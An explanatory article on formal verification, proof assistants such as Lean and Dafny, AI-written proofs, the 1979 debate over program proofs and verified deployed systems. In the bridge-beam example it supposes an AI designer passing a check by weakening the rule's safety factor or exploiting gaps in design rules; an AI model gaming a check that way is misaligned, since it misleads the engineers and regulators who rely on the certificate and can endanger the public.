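# Using AI with Formal Verification and Proof Checkers to Support Mathematicians and Engineers

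## What does a proof checker check?

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a mathematical argument and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The argument has to be in a formal language, one exact enough for a machine to parse. Formal verification means proving a precise claim with a computer checking every step. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Avigad, de Moura and colleagues) treats ordinary theorems and claims about hardware, software and network protocols as one subject, since all of them are precise claims to be proved. For decades people wrote these proofs slowly by hand. AI systems now write many of them, so what a pass from the checker establishes has become a practical question.

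A formal statement is a theorem's claim, written in the checker's language without its proof. A proof is a chain of steps that leads from axioms, which the system accepts without proof, to the claim. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reserves the term "formal proof" for one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics. A person could in theory do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that in practice software does it.

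A proof assistant combines a language in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs with the tools for checking them. The main ones are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. Most users also rely on a library of earlier theorems. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000, so a proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from there.

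### The sum of two even numbers

On paper the proof takes one line. If a is twice some number and b is twice another, then a + b is twice the sum of those two numbers. Lean's online textbook works through this example, and with different names its proof reads:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem sum_is_even (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
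  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ =>
    ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The line that begins with `def` defines a natural number `a` as even when there exists (∃) a `k` with a = 2 × k. The formal statement starts at `theorem`. It names the assumption that a is even `ha` and the assumption that b is even `hb`, and puts the claim after its last colon. The claim ends at `:=`, and everything after that is the proof.

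The `match` line splits each assumption into its parts. Any proof that a is even must contain a number whose double is a, so Lean can split `ha` into that number, `m`, and a proof, `hm`, that a = 2 × m. It splits `hb` into `n` and `hn` in the same way. The last line proves the conclusion by building the same kind of pair from the number m + n and a proof that a + b = 2 × (m + n).

The person supplies the idea, m + n, and automation proves the equation that goes with it. The word `by` calls a tactic, a small program that constructs a piece of proof. Here the tactic is `rw`, for "rewrite". It replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, then uses the library theorem `Nat.mul_add` to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now 2 × m + 2 × n, so `rw` completes the proof. Lean also infers that `a` and `b` in the theorem are natural numbers, which nobody wrote down. Stronger tactics need less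 guidance. For example, `omega` would prove the equation without a list of rewrites. However, the 2026 lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* warn that `omega` handles only linear arithmetic and fails when two variables are multiplied together.

Lean first translates this text into a much simpler core language, and the kernel checks only the translation. There, a proof is one explicit expression, called a "term". Every proposition is a type, much as "integer" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an object of that type. According to Lean's manual, the kernel does only type checking. Here it confirms that m + n is a natural number, that the object beside it proves exactly the equation a + b = 2 × (m + n), and that each cited theorem fits the place where the proof cites it.

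If the author had offered m × n instead, the equation would not follow, and `rw` would stop with an error. If a buggy tactic produced an invalid term anyway, the kernel would reject it. *Introduction to Lean* gives the usual name for this design, the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who built an early proof checker. Tens of thousands of lines of tactics and other machinery may contain bugs, but the system stays sound as long as the kernel is correct.

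### A program and its specification

To prove something about a program, somebody must first write a specification of what the program has to do. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation that much of the field still uses. Its modern form, the Hoare triple, is written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards.

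Take {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0}, where := means "set y to". Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards. Whatever has to be true of y afterwards must be true of x + 1 beforehand, so one substitutes x + 1 for y in the postcondition and gets

{x + 1 > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0}

which holds by the axiom alone. What remains is to get from the precondition in the original triple to this one, that is, to prove that x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 > 0. Engineers call such a leftover a verification condition. It contains no program any more, only arithmetic. The person writes the triple, a tool can generate the condition, and a tactic or a solver can usually prove it.

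The condition is true of the integers, but not on every computer. Hoare illustrated this with a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If 3 + 1 wraps round to 0, then x = 3 gives y = 0 and the triple is false. If the machine stays at its maximum instead, y = 3 and the triple holds. If the overflowing program never finishes, the triple holds vacuously, because it covers only runs that finish.

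Loops need one more idea, because a loop may go round any number of times and no fixed number of substitutions will cover it. Hoare's example divides x by y, both non-negative integers, through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
  (r := r - y;  q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). At each step, x = r + y × q. This equation is a loop invariant, an assertion that is true on entry to the loop and stays true after every pass. On entry, r is x and q is 0, so the equation is x = x + y × 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y × q does not change. The loop stops when the test y ≤ r fails. At that point r is less than y so, by the invariant, q is the quotient and r is the remainder. Hoare's formal version of this argument has twelve lines, each with its justification, and he called it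 "excessively tedious".

Hoare also conceded that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. His triple for the division program has no precondition, so y may be 0, in which case each subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs for ever. The triple is still a theorem. To prove that the loop stops, a user must require y > 0 and identify a quantity, here r, that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

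### Proof assistants, solver-based verifiers and model checkers

A proof assistant lets the user state nearly anything a mathematician can, whether about infinite sets or a compression program. The user then has to supply the proof, with help from tactics, which takes considerable work. In return, the proof holds for every case the statement covers, and the verdict depends on a small kernel.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a comparable tool for Rust, divide the work differently. The user writes the code along with its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. According to the lecture notes *Automated verification with SMT*, Dafny turns all of this into one big formula and uses an SMT solver to check whether the formula is always true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that settles logical formulas about numbers, arrays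 and the like without human steps. The user doesn't write out the proof, but Leino (2017), in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny*, explains that the automatic verifier still depends on hints such as invariants.

Dafny's introductory guide has two small examples of checking code against a specification. In the first, a method sets `more` to x + y and `less` to x − y, and its specification requires that less < x < more. Dafny rejects the method because y might be negative, but accepts it with the precondition 0 < y. In the second, a method computes absolute values correctly, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. Dafny rejects a caller's true assertion that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because it checks the call using only the method's specification, which a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy. Dafny can also reject a program because its solver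 is not powerful enough to prove it correct, and the guide acknowledges that this can be hard to distinguish from a real mismatch between code and specification.

A pass from Dafny covers all inputs, as a Lean proof does, but relying on it means trusting more software, namely the translation into a formula and the solver, both large programs. Everything that must be correct for a result to be reliable is called the trusted base. In a talk on software verification, Lean's developers (2026) called Dafny's "vast". They are competitors, but the description is fair with respect to size. They also have experience with solvers, since Leonardo de Moura created Z3, the solver Dafny uses, and started Lean after finding that minor edits to code kept breaking solver-made proofs of whole programs. The two approaches are now converging. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, was faster than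 Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary results reported in the talk.

Model checkers, such as SPIN and TLC, do not need a written proof. The user describes a system as a set of states with moves between them, and specifies a property that must always hold. The program then searches the reachable states for a violation. Suppose two processes share a printer, and each checks that the printer is free before taking it. A model checker will find the order of events in which both check, both find it free and both take it. It will report that sequence, which an engineer may value more than a proof. If the program visits every reachable state and finds no violation, the property holds for the model. Thirty on/off switches have about a billion possible states, so users often simplify the system or limit the number of steps. The guarantee then covers only the simplified system or the shorter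 runs.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The kernel could easily check the proof about even numbers because the proof supplied m + n. Finding such an expression can be arbitrarily hard. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A computer can test all possible texts in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. No one can compute in advance how long to keep looking, because a computable limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof would let the search decide whether a proof exists, which Church and Turing showed is impossible. A short statement may therefore have only enormously long proofs.

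A proof checker checks that each step fits a pattern, and needs no insight into why the author took the step. Hoare remarked that his assignment axiom is such a pattern, and that it is "easy to check whether any finite text conforms to the pattern". Checking can still take a long time. A two-word Lean proof can make the kernel do a long calculation, and Lean's manual acknowledges that a determined person can write input on which the kernel never finishes. The kernel does not accept the proof in that case.

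A proof checker therefore applies the same test to a term whether it comes from a Fields medallist, a language model or a random generator. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, wrote in Asterisk that mathematicians who use a proof checker "don't have to trust each other, or even fully understand each other's work".

However, a Lean file is a program as well as a proof, and it can run code while Lean processes it. A dishonest author could change the notation so that a theorem appears to be a different one, or add a result without passing it to the kernel. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends checking both with comparator. The user writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and confirms that the two statements match,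 including every definition they use. In its strictest mode, it also checks the exported proof with several independently written kernels.

### What a successful check leaves open

Even then a user has to settle these questions in some other way:

- Is the statement the intended one? If the definition of `IsEven` had let k be a fraction, every number would count as even, and much the same proof would pass.
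- Are the axioms acceptable? Lean's manual lists three as standard, among them the axiom of choice, and the command `#print axioms` shows which ones a theorem uses. The command matters because `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, enters the system as an axiom too, and the editor's tick can appear beside a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma. As for the underlying logic, Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that translates a close relative of it into ordinary set theory with some additional assumptions about very large sets.
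- Is the checker right? A defect in the kernel could let a false statement through, and so in principle could the hardware or the operating system. Separately written kernels reduce the risk, since an error would have to affect all of them at once.
- Does the model match the machine? A proof about a program concerns a mathematical description of it. *Trust*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean's type checker, reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what else must hold when somebody runs the compiled program: Lean's compiler, the C compiler after it, and any hand-written substitutes for Lean functions must all preserve the program's meaning. Hoare hoped that proofs would one day cover the compiler and the circuits too, which would leave "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

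## What would AI proof checking do for mathematicians and engineers?

The proposal is for AI to do the slow work of writing proofs in the checker's language. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so people could use the result without trusting the AI. AI could do three jobs this way.

One use is to check an argument that a person already has. Suppose a mathematician has written a twenty-page informal proof, that is, one in ordinary mathematical prose, and worries about a step on page 12. AI translates the statement and the proof into Lean, fills in the details that the author left out, and reports any step that it cannot get the kernel to accept. A reported step may be wrong, but the AI may also have misread it or failed to prove something true. Even if the whole proof passes, the AI may have replaced a faulty step with a different argument, in which case the theorem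 is right but the author's proof of it is wrong.

AI could also prove a claim for which the person has no proof, such as a conjecture or a property of a design (for example, that a signalling system never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track). Scientific American's *Mathematicians’ Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent* describes a modest early version, Caltech's 2024 "co-pilot". When the user clicks a button, the program suggests several possible next steps that Lean has already screened. Animashree Anandkumar, who leads the project, says the suggestions "will all be correct", meaning that Lean accepts them, but a valid step may still not lead to a proof. If the AI finds no proof, the claim may be false or just hard to prove, and the person will know which only if somebody finds a counterexample or a proof.

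AI could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, so that a person would review only the specification and not the code. For a program that sorts a list, the specification must require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

| Job | Who states the claim | Who proves it | Who checks it | What the person must still trust |
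|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an argument | The person, in prose, which AI translates | The person, with AI filling in details | The proof checker | That the translated statement means the same as the original |
| Prove a claim | The person, in formal language or in prose that AI translates | AI | The proof checker | That the statement and its definitions say what the person meant |
| Write code with a proof | The person, who writes or approves the specification | AI, which also writes the code | The proof checker | That the specification covers everything that matters, and that the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes |

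In every row the person also relies on the axioms and on the checker itself.

### The idea before AI could carry it out

Most of these ideas are about sixty years old. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1962), the computer scientist John McCarthy described debugging as testing a program on cases one hopes are typical until it seems to work. He wanted programmers to prove instead that a program meets its specifications, and to have a computer check the proof. He thought such proofs could be fairly easy to write, because a machine will do far more work on each step than a human reader will, so the steps can be bigger. In his *On the Relations between Computation and Mathematical Logic*, from the same period, a proof may even contain a request that the machine search a tree of possibilities for the missing part. The obstacle, he thought, was that logicians had designed their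 formal systems for proving theorems about the systems, with little thought for anyone who wanted to prove theorems in them.

*The Proofchecker*, by McCarthy's student Paul Abrahams (1961), described a program ultimately intended to check textbook proofs. The user gave it one proof step at a time, and it used hand-written rules of thumb to try to construct the sequence of formal steps behind each.

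In the first large project, people translated the proofs into formal language themselves. *AUTOMATH, a language for mathematics* (de Bruijn, 1968) presented a language in which any text that obeys the grammar should correspond to correct mathematics, and a computer can check that it does. An Automath text could follow the organisation of an ordinary proof, but the user had to spell out every detail, after which the coding was routine. A system of abbreviations kept the effort from growing as the mathematics became more advanced. According to TU Eindhoven's *About Automath*, the project covered a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, with limited computing power and almost no software for editing text. De Bruijn wrote that with a theorem "short statements have to be remembered, long arguments can be forgotten", and he saw that a library of checked results would let people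 use the statements without repeating the arguments.

*The QED Manifesto* (1994), an anonymous pamphlet, called for a single public system that would hold all important mathematics, with every proof machine-checked. Engineers would be able to use parts of the system to build mathematical models of aircraft or mines. The manifesto hardly relied on AI, but it stated the principle behind using AI with proof checkers, which is that for soundness, it does not matter whether "humans, dumb programs, smart programs" or some mixture of them wrote the proofs. It optimistically estimated that expert users could check mathematics in at most ten times as long as a skilled mathematician takes to write it out at the level of an advanced undergraduate textbook, and that one mathematician in a thousand would probably be enough to build the system.

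In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, Freek Wiedijk estimated that a basic library would take about 140 person-years, not counting work on the checker. His 2007 paper, *The QED manifesto revisited*, tried to explain why nobody was using anything like the QED system. The technique worked. By March of that year, people had used various proof assistants to formalize 77 theorems from a list of 100 well-known ones. But very few people were doing it, and Wiedijk thought this was because formalization had no "killer application". After a lot of hard work, a mathematician had some files that looked like program code and had no further use. The files made the result completely certain, but the ordinary version was already beautiful and understandable, "so not much is gained". They were also useless for explaining the mathematics to anyone else. Wiedijk still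 expected that people would one day routinely formalize most of their proofs, and sooner than his colleagues thought.

AI could reduce the work of formally checking proofs, but that is only part of what would make checking useful. A certificate adds little to a proof that every competent reader already believes, even if producing the certificate takes no work. AI may also have given proof checking the application it lacked, because AI systems produce proofs and programs that no person has ever understood, and a mechanical check of those is very valuable.

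### The case for using AI

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed autoformalization, in which an AI system reads mathematics written for people and turns it into statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft of a paper he published the next year, he noted that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. At that rate, people would never formalize much of mathematics. His main aim was to train AI to reason, and he expected reasoning and translation to improve each other, because a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in a written argument and a better translator supplies more material for learning to reason.

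Szegedy listed all three jobs among the benefits. The system would verify existing and new papers. It would soon solve problems at least as well as people, so mathematicians would move from solving puzzles to posing questions. It would also produce a formal specification, a program and a correctness proof together from a description in ordinary language.

Szegedy acknowledged that translation is hard because a paper may depend on an assumption stated many pages earlier, use one word in two senses, or rely on a textbook's definition that differs slightly from the one in the formal library. If a system learns from its own translations, a weak filter will also let mistranslations into the training data, and each round will be worse than the last. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone credits Szegedy with a safeguard in which the AI translates the text into code and then back into English, and the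 result is compared with the original. This should catch many changes of meaning, though not a misreading that the AI repeats in both directions. Automatic translation had begun to look practical by 2022, when Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models had translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly.

For mathematicians, the appeal is mostly that AI could take over tedious work. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and Imperial College London, told Scientific American that something self-evident may take several pages of Lean code. He expects language models to write this code eventually, so that mathematicians can just state what is obvious to their colleagues.

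In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal software verification into the mainstream. He argued that skipping proofs had been rational for most systems because the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Language models were already getting good at writing proofs under expert guidance, and Kleppmann thought full automation within a few years was easy to imagine. AI also increases demand for verification, because somebody has to check all the code it writes, and he would rather have a proof than a human review. Writing proofs suits language models unusually well because they can try again whenever the checker rejects an invented step. Kleppmann suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would be slow to notice that the methods had become practical.

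Kleppmann imagined that programmers would read AI-written code as rarely as they now read the machine code a compiler produces. The comparison is a little generous, because a source program settles what the machine must compute, whereas a specification usually leaves a lot open. It will not cover how long the program takes, or whether it copies passwords into a log file, unless somebody thought to include these things. Kleppmann recognised that the difficulty would move to the specification, and that reading and writing one takes expertise, but he still saw this as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. He thought AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties was manageable. Szegedy had gone further and hoped that anybody with good ideas could build complex and safe systems without specialists. That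 seems too hopeful as long as somebody has to read the formal specification and notice what is missing from it.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) describes the division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is hundreds of pages long and few people could check it, but the statement is short: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If somebody writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a person has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. After an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, Miranda added that expert review alone would not keep up with such arguments.

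Checking the question still takes care, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. Suppose the AI translates Fermat's theorem as the claim that no positive x, y and z satisfy the equation for *every* n greater than 2. This looks much like the original but is easy to prove. Since z must be larger than both x and y, zⁿ outgrows xⁿ + yⁿ as n increases, so the two cannot stay equal. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader would think the AI had proved Fermat's theorem.

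Fermat's theorem is also a favourable case, because its statement needs only whole numbers. *The QED Manifesto* estimated that the internal documentation of a new microprocessor might run to thousands of pages and that an airliner's specification would be at least ten times as complex, so a person checking either one would have far more to read.

### A beam that must carry twice its load

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has proposed that engineers write the design rules for bridges in Lean. AI could then prove, as a theorem, that a particular design follows the rules. In a very small example, the only rule is that a beam must be able to carry twice its load. The load is 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a one-tonne car, and the beam's rated capacity is 24 kN.

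```
def MeetsRule (load capacity : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 * load ≤ capacity

theorem beam_ok : MeetsRule 10 24 := by
  unfold MeetsRule
  decide

theorem ok_up_to_12 (load : Nat) (h : load ≤ 12) :
    MeetsRule load 24 := by
  unfold MeetsRule
  omega
```

The definition states the rule that a beam's capacity must be at least twice its load. In `beam_ok`, the tactic `unfold` replaces the name of the rule with its content, which leaves 2 × 10 ≤ 24, and `decide` does the arithmetic. Twice the load is 20 kN, so the beam passes with 4 kN to spare. With a capacity of 18 kN, the proof would fail, and an AI designer would have to choose a stronger beam to meet the rule. But it could also make the proof succeed by changing the 2 in the rule to a 1, so the engineer must keep control of the definitions.

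A calculator could have checked `beam_ok`. The other theorem covers every load up to 12 kN at once, but only in whole kilonewtons. This version cannot express a load of 12.5 kN, which would break the rule. Proof becomes more useful when a code has hundreds of rules, a bridge has thousands of parts, and the design changes every week. Omohundro also stresses that anyone can check the certificate, including a buyer or a regulator.

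The certificate establishes only that these two numbers satisfy this rule, not that the load will stay at 10 kN or that the beam can really carry 24 kN. Suppose the 24 came from the formula 4 × σ × Z / L, which gives the load at which a beam supported at each end and loaded in the middle begins to bend permanently. Here σ is the stress at which the steel yields, Z measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the distance between the supports. With σ = 250 N/mm², Z = 96,000 mm³ and L = 4,000 mm, the formula gives 24,000 N, or 24 kN. The engineer could write this formula in Lean too, so that the proof covered the capacity calculation, but would then be taking the 250 on trust. If the mill delivers steel that yields at 200 N/mm², the real capacity is 19.2 kN, and the beam breaks the rule even though the theorem is still true.

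A proof can show that one mathematical description agrees with another, but not that either matches a physical object. *The QED Manifesto* had already acknowledged this limit, and using more Lean will not remove it. Someone still has to test the steel in a beam and inspect the beam again after ten years. Marblestone has a similar doubt about plans to verify factories, which he thinks will depend on how far formal systems can capture such settings.

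The rule may also be inadequate, since it doesn't cover rust, fatigue or a ship hitting the bridge. One critic of Omohundro's suggestion argued that existing design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably do so while obeying every rule. An AI that searches thousands of designs for the cheapest one that passes could find the same gaps without any bad intentions. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and proposed writing stricter ones and proving that designs comply with them. Engineers would still have to work out what the stricter rules should be.

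## Why did few engineers use formal verification before AI?

Kleppmann is largely right that, for most software, a proof would have cost the maker more than the bugs it prevented. Engineers used formal verification mainly where a failure could kill people, or where a mistake was very expensive to fix once customers had the product. Everyone else relied on testing. In slides for a talk, Bowen (2025) still describes formal methods, the wider family of mathematical techniques that includes verification, as "little used in practice" except for safety and security.

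Researchers had hoped for wider use. By the early 1970s, soon after Hoare published his logic, some of them were using theorem provers on Pascal programs, and by the middle of the decade they had programming languages designed for verification, according to the software consultant Hillel Wayne in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*. One argument for the effort was that engineers would need proofs to build much larger programs, because bugs are common and any of them might bring a system down. Programs kept growing without them, and the mathematician John D. Cook recounts that Hoare himself later asked, "Why have twenty years of pessimistic predictions been falsified?"

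### The 1979 critique

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is the best-known attack on formal verification. Advocates of verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics, but the paper argued that they had misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe a theorem.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, then circulates a draft, then submits a paper. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and at each step someone may notice a mistake. The process is slow and fallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory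 results about the same topological object, and neither could find a mistake in the other's calculations. The Japanese group reconsidered its result only after a third group's proof agreed with the Americans. In both cases, other mathematicians exposed the problem without using formal logic.

The critics argued that program proofs could never go through this process because nobody would read them. The proofs are long but shallow, mostly chains of substitutions with no ideas anyone would want to share. The critics imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to accept this on faith. In practice, they said, the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because any sufficiently large real program has mistakes.

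The critics also thought that advocates of verification were generalising from toy examples. The specification of a textbook algorithm is short and may stay the same for centuries, but the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems fill volumes and change daily or even hourly, and somebody has to translate the customer's informal requirements into a formal text, a step that no proof can cover. Changing a single line can break a program, so the critics saw no reason to expect that an old proof would help with a new version, or that proofs of the parts would amount to a proof of the whole. They cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in production systems, and considered such code unverifiable by definition.

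The critics' last worry was overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. The critics compared this to the belief that the *Titanic* could not sink.

### The replies

That November, the journal printed a batch of letters titled *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), many of them from delighted practitioners. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. He wrote that adequate testing would find the serious coding errors, but the most expensive mistakes were in the specifications. As a user, he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48% of their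 hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all staff hours, went to emergency fixes and routine debugging. Even flawless code would have saved these organisations little labour, though the figure does not include the harm bugs did to anyone else.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist then at SRI International, replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that no "general election" can settle the matter. He compared a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the journal, had just set detailed rules for the algorithms it printed, even for comments and indentation, but did not require authors to show that the algorithms worked. Lamport asked only that authors convince readers by the ordinary human standards of mathematics. In a later note on this *Letter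 to the Editor* (1979), he granted that the critique had made some excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between reasonable engineers who ignored verification and its most naive enthusiasts, of whom he admitted there were "quite a few".

W. D. Maurer, who believed in verification, answered the critique quotation by quotation. Like Kleppmann decades later, he pointed out that nobody reads a compiler's output either. He also thought the critics were wrong about changes to programs. If a programmer rewrites one subroutine and it still meets its precondition and postcondition, the proofs of the code that calls it remain valid. A program with *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program, which together verify the whole program. But Maurer conceded the critics' point about specifications. Verifiers had "no way of proving what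 users want", and he expected verified programs to do things like send out a cheque for $0.00 because their specifications didn't forbid it.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agreed that proof is a social activity but disagreed that this counts against verification. They argued that a proof is meant both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why, and that a computer can do the certifying while people do the explaining. The 1979 critics had also quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take two thousand pages. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan replied that this estimate ignores libraries of checked lemmas, which a formal proof can cite.

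The objection about blind faith has merit, because an automatic verifier may itself be a large program with bugs. A proof assistant's small kernel largely resolves this, since specialists have to scrutinise only the kernel and not the 20,000 lines.

### What engineers did verify

Railway engineers were among the first to use proof on a large scale. They used the B method. The engineer starts with a very abstract model of the system and a list of properties that must always hold, such as two trains never occupying the same block of track. The engineer then adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the properties still hold, until the model is concrete enough for a tool to translate into code. Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which is driverless, opened in 1998 with safety software developed from about 115,000 lines of B. The driverless shuttle at Roissy airport came next, and its developers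 skipped unit testing altogether, according to *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026). They still had to check by hand that the model agreed with the requirements, which were written in ordinary language.

In the mid-1990s, engineers from Rockwell Collins and SRI used a proof assistant on the AAMP5, an aircraft processor, but proved only a small sample of its instructions correct. Chip makers had a financial reason to do more after 1994, when users discovered that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Nobody was hurt, and most users would never have noticed the error, but Intel could not fix the chips it had already sold, so it offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Intel and its competitor AMD went on to use formal proof for arithmetic circuits. *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019) reports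 that even an editor reprinting the 1979 critique in a book of classic papers noted that verification was in wide use for hardware designs.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, was a landmark in software verification. A proof about source code normally applies to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct, and CompCert largely removes the need to take that on trust. It translates a program in about 20 passes. For each verified pass, its developers proved in Rocq that the output can behave only in ways that the input allows, and they combined these proofs into one for the whole chain. They left some parts at either end unverified, including the assembler and linker. Researchers later tested several compilers with randomly generated programs and found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. After six years of processor time, they had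 found none in the verified parts of CompCert. But programs compiled with CompCert run 10–20% slower than those compiled with GCC with optimisations turned on.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved in Isabelle that 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and runs to about 200,000 lines. They later added proofs of security properties and of the step from C to machine code. In this case verification did not make the product slow. According to Huang and colleagues, seL4 passes messages between programs 2 to 10 times faster than some other microkernels.

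Amazon Web Services showed that an ordinary commercial firm might want proofs too. Its engineers first checked designs by modeling them in TLA+, a specification language, and running a model checker on the models. In 2015 they reported that this had found a bug in a database design that reviews and tests had missed. Reproducing the bug took at least 35 steps. Amazon later had parts of its internet encryption software, s2n, formally verified, partly so that it could explain to customers why they should trust the software.

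The table gives approximate sizes and efforts, mostly from Huang and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover the whole development and others only the proof.

| System | What the proof covers | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B nuclear reactor, protection software | Code meets its specification | 150,000 lines | 250 person-years |
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | Mainly that the program cannot crash | 250,000 lines | Over 50 person-years |
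| Roissy airport shuttle | Safety rules, and agreement between model and code | 158,000 lines | 50 person-days for the interactive part of the proof |
| CompCert | Compiled program behaves as the source allows | 100,000 lines of Rocq, including proofs | 6 person-years |
| seL4 | C code meets its specification | 8,700 lines of C | 20.5 person-years |
| Amazon s2n | Correctness and security of selected code | 700 lines | Over 3 person-years |

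iFACTS, which predicts the paths of aircraft and warns of conflicts, could be so large because its developers mostly asked for less. They wanted to know above all that the program would never divide by zero or write outside its memory. Tools generated over 150,000 verification conditions from the code and proved almost 99% of them automatically. Sizewell B shows how expensive it can be to start late. Its analysts worked on software that others had already written, and their team grew from 15 to 95 people. They raised about 2,000 comments, but found no major fault.

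Tools that required even less work from their users were more widely adopted. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes Astrée, which automatically showed that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software is free of run-time errors. Microsoft included a tool in its Windows development kit that checks whether device drivers call the operating system in a permitted order. Engineers could use both tools without writing a proof.

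Few deployed systems had been formally verified. Huang and colleagues searched the literature and circulated a questionnaire, and identified 65 candidates. Only 32 were both formally verified and in use, and the researchers could confirm that 21 of these were still active. They surely missed some, since companies do not always publish such work, but they also relied on papers that mostly report successes. Many other projects ended as soon as the research was finished.

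### How the 1979 predictions turned out

De Millo and colleagues were right that program proofs would be long. Their imaginary verifier produced about 67 lines of proof for each line of program, and the real seL4 proof has about 23 for each line of C. But they were wrong to claim that no verifier would ever accept a serious program and that a proof is worthless unless people read it.

Maurer was closer to the truth about changing programs. The seL4 team found that verifying a large new feature took less than a tenth of the original effort, and the iFACTS tools could recheck a small change in seconds. But a tenth of 20 person-years is still two person-years, and many firms now release software every day. For those firms the critics' conclusion was right, although they overstated their reason for it.

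The argument about specifications has held up best. Manual inspection of Ironclad Apps, a verified set of network programs from Microsoft, revealed three bugs in the specification. CoCon's developers proved that the core of their conference management system would keep papers and reviews confidential, then found a bug in the unverified web interface that could have revealed them anyway. Huang and colleagues found no verified graphical user interfaces outside research prototypes. Most of the successes, which include no payroll systems, are compilers, operating systems, cryptography and control software, for which it is fairly clear what "correct" means.

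### When a proof was worth its cost

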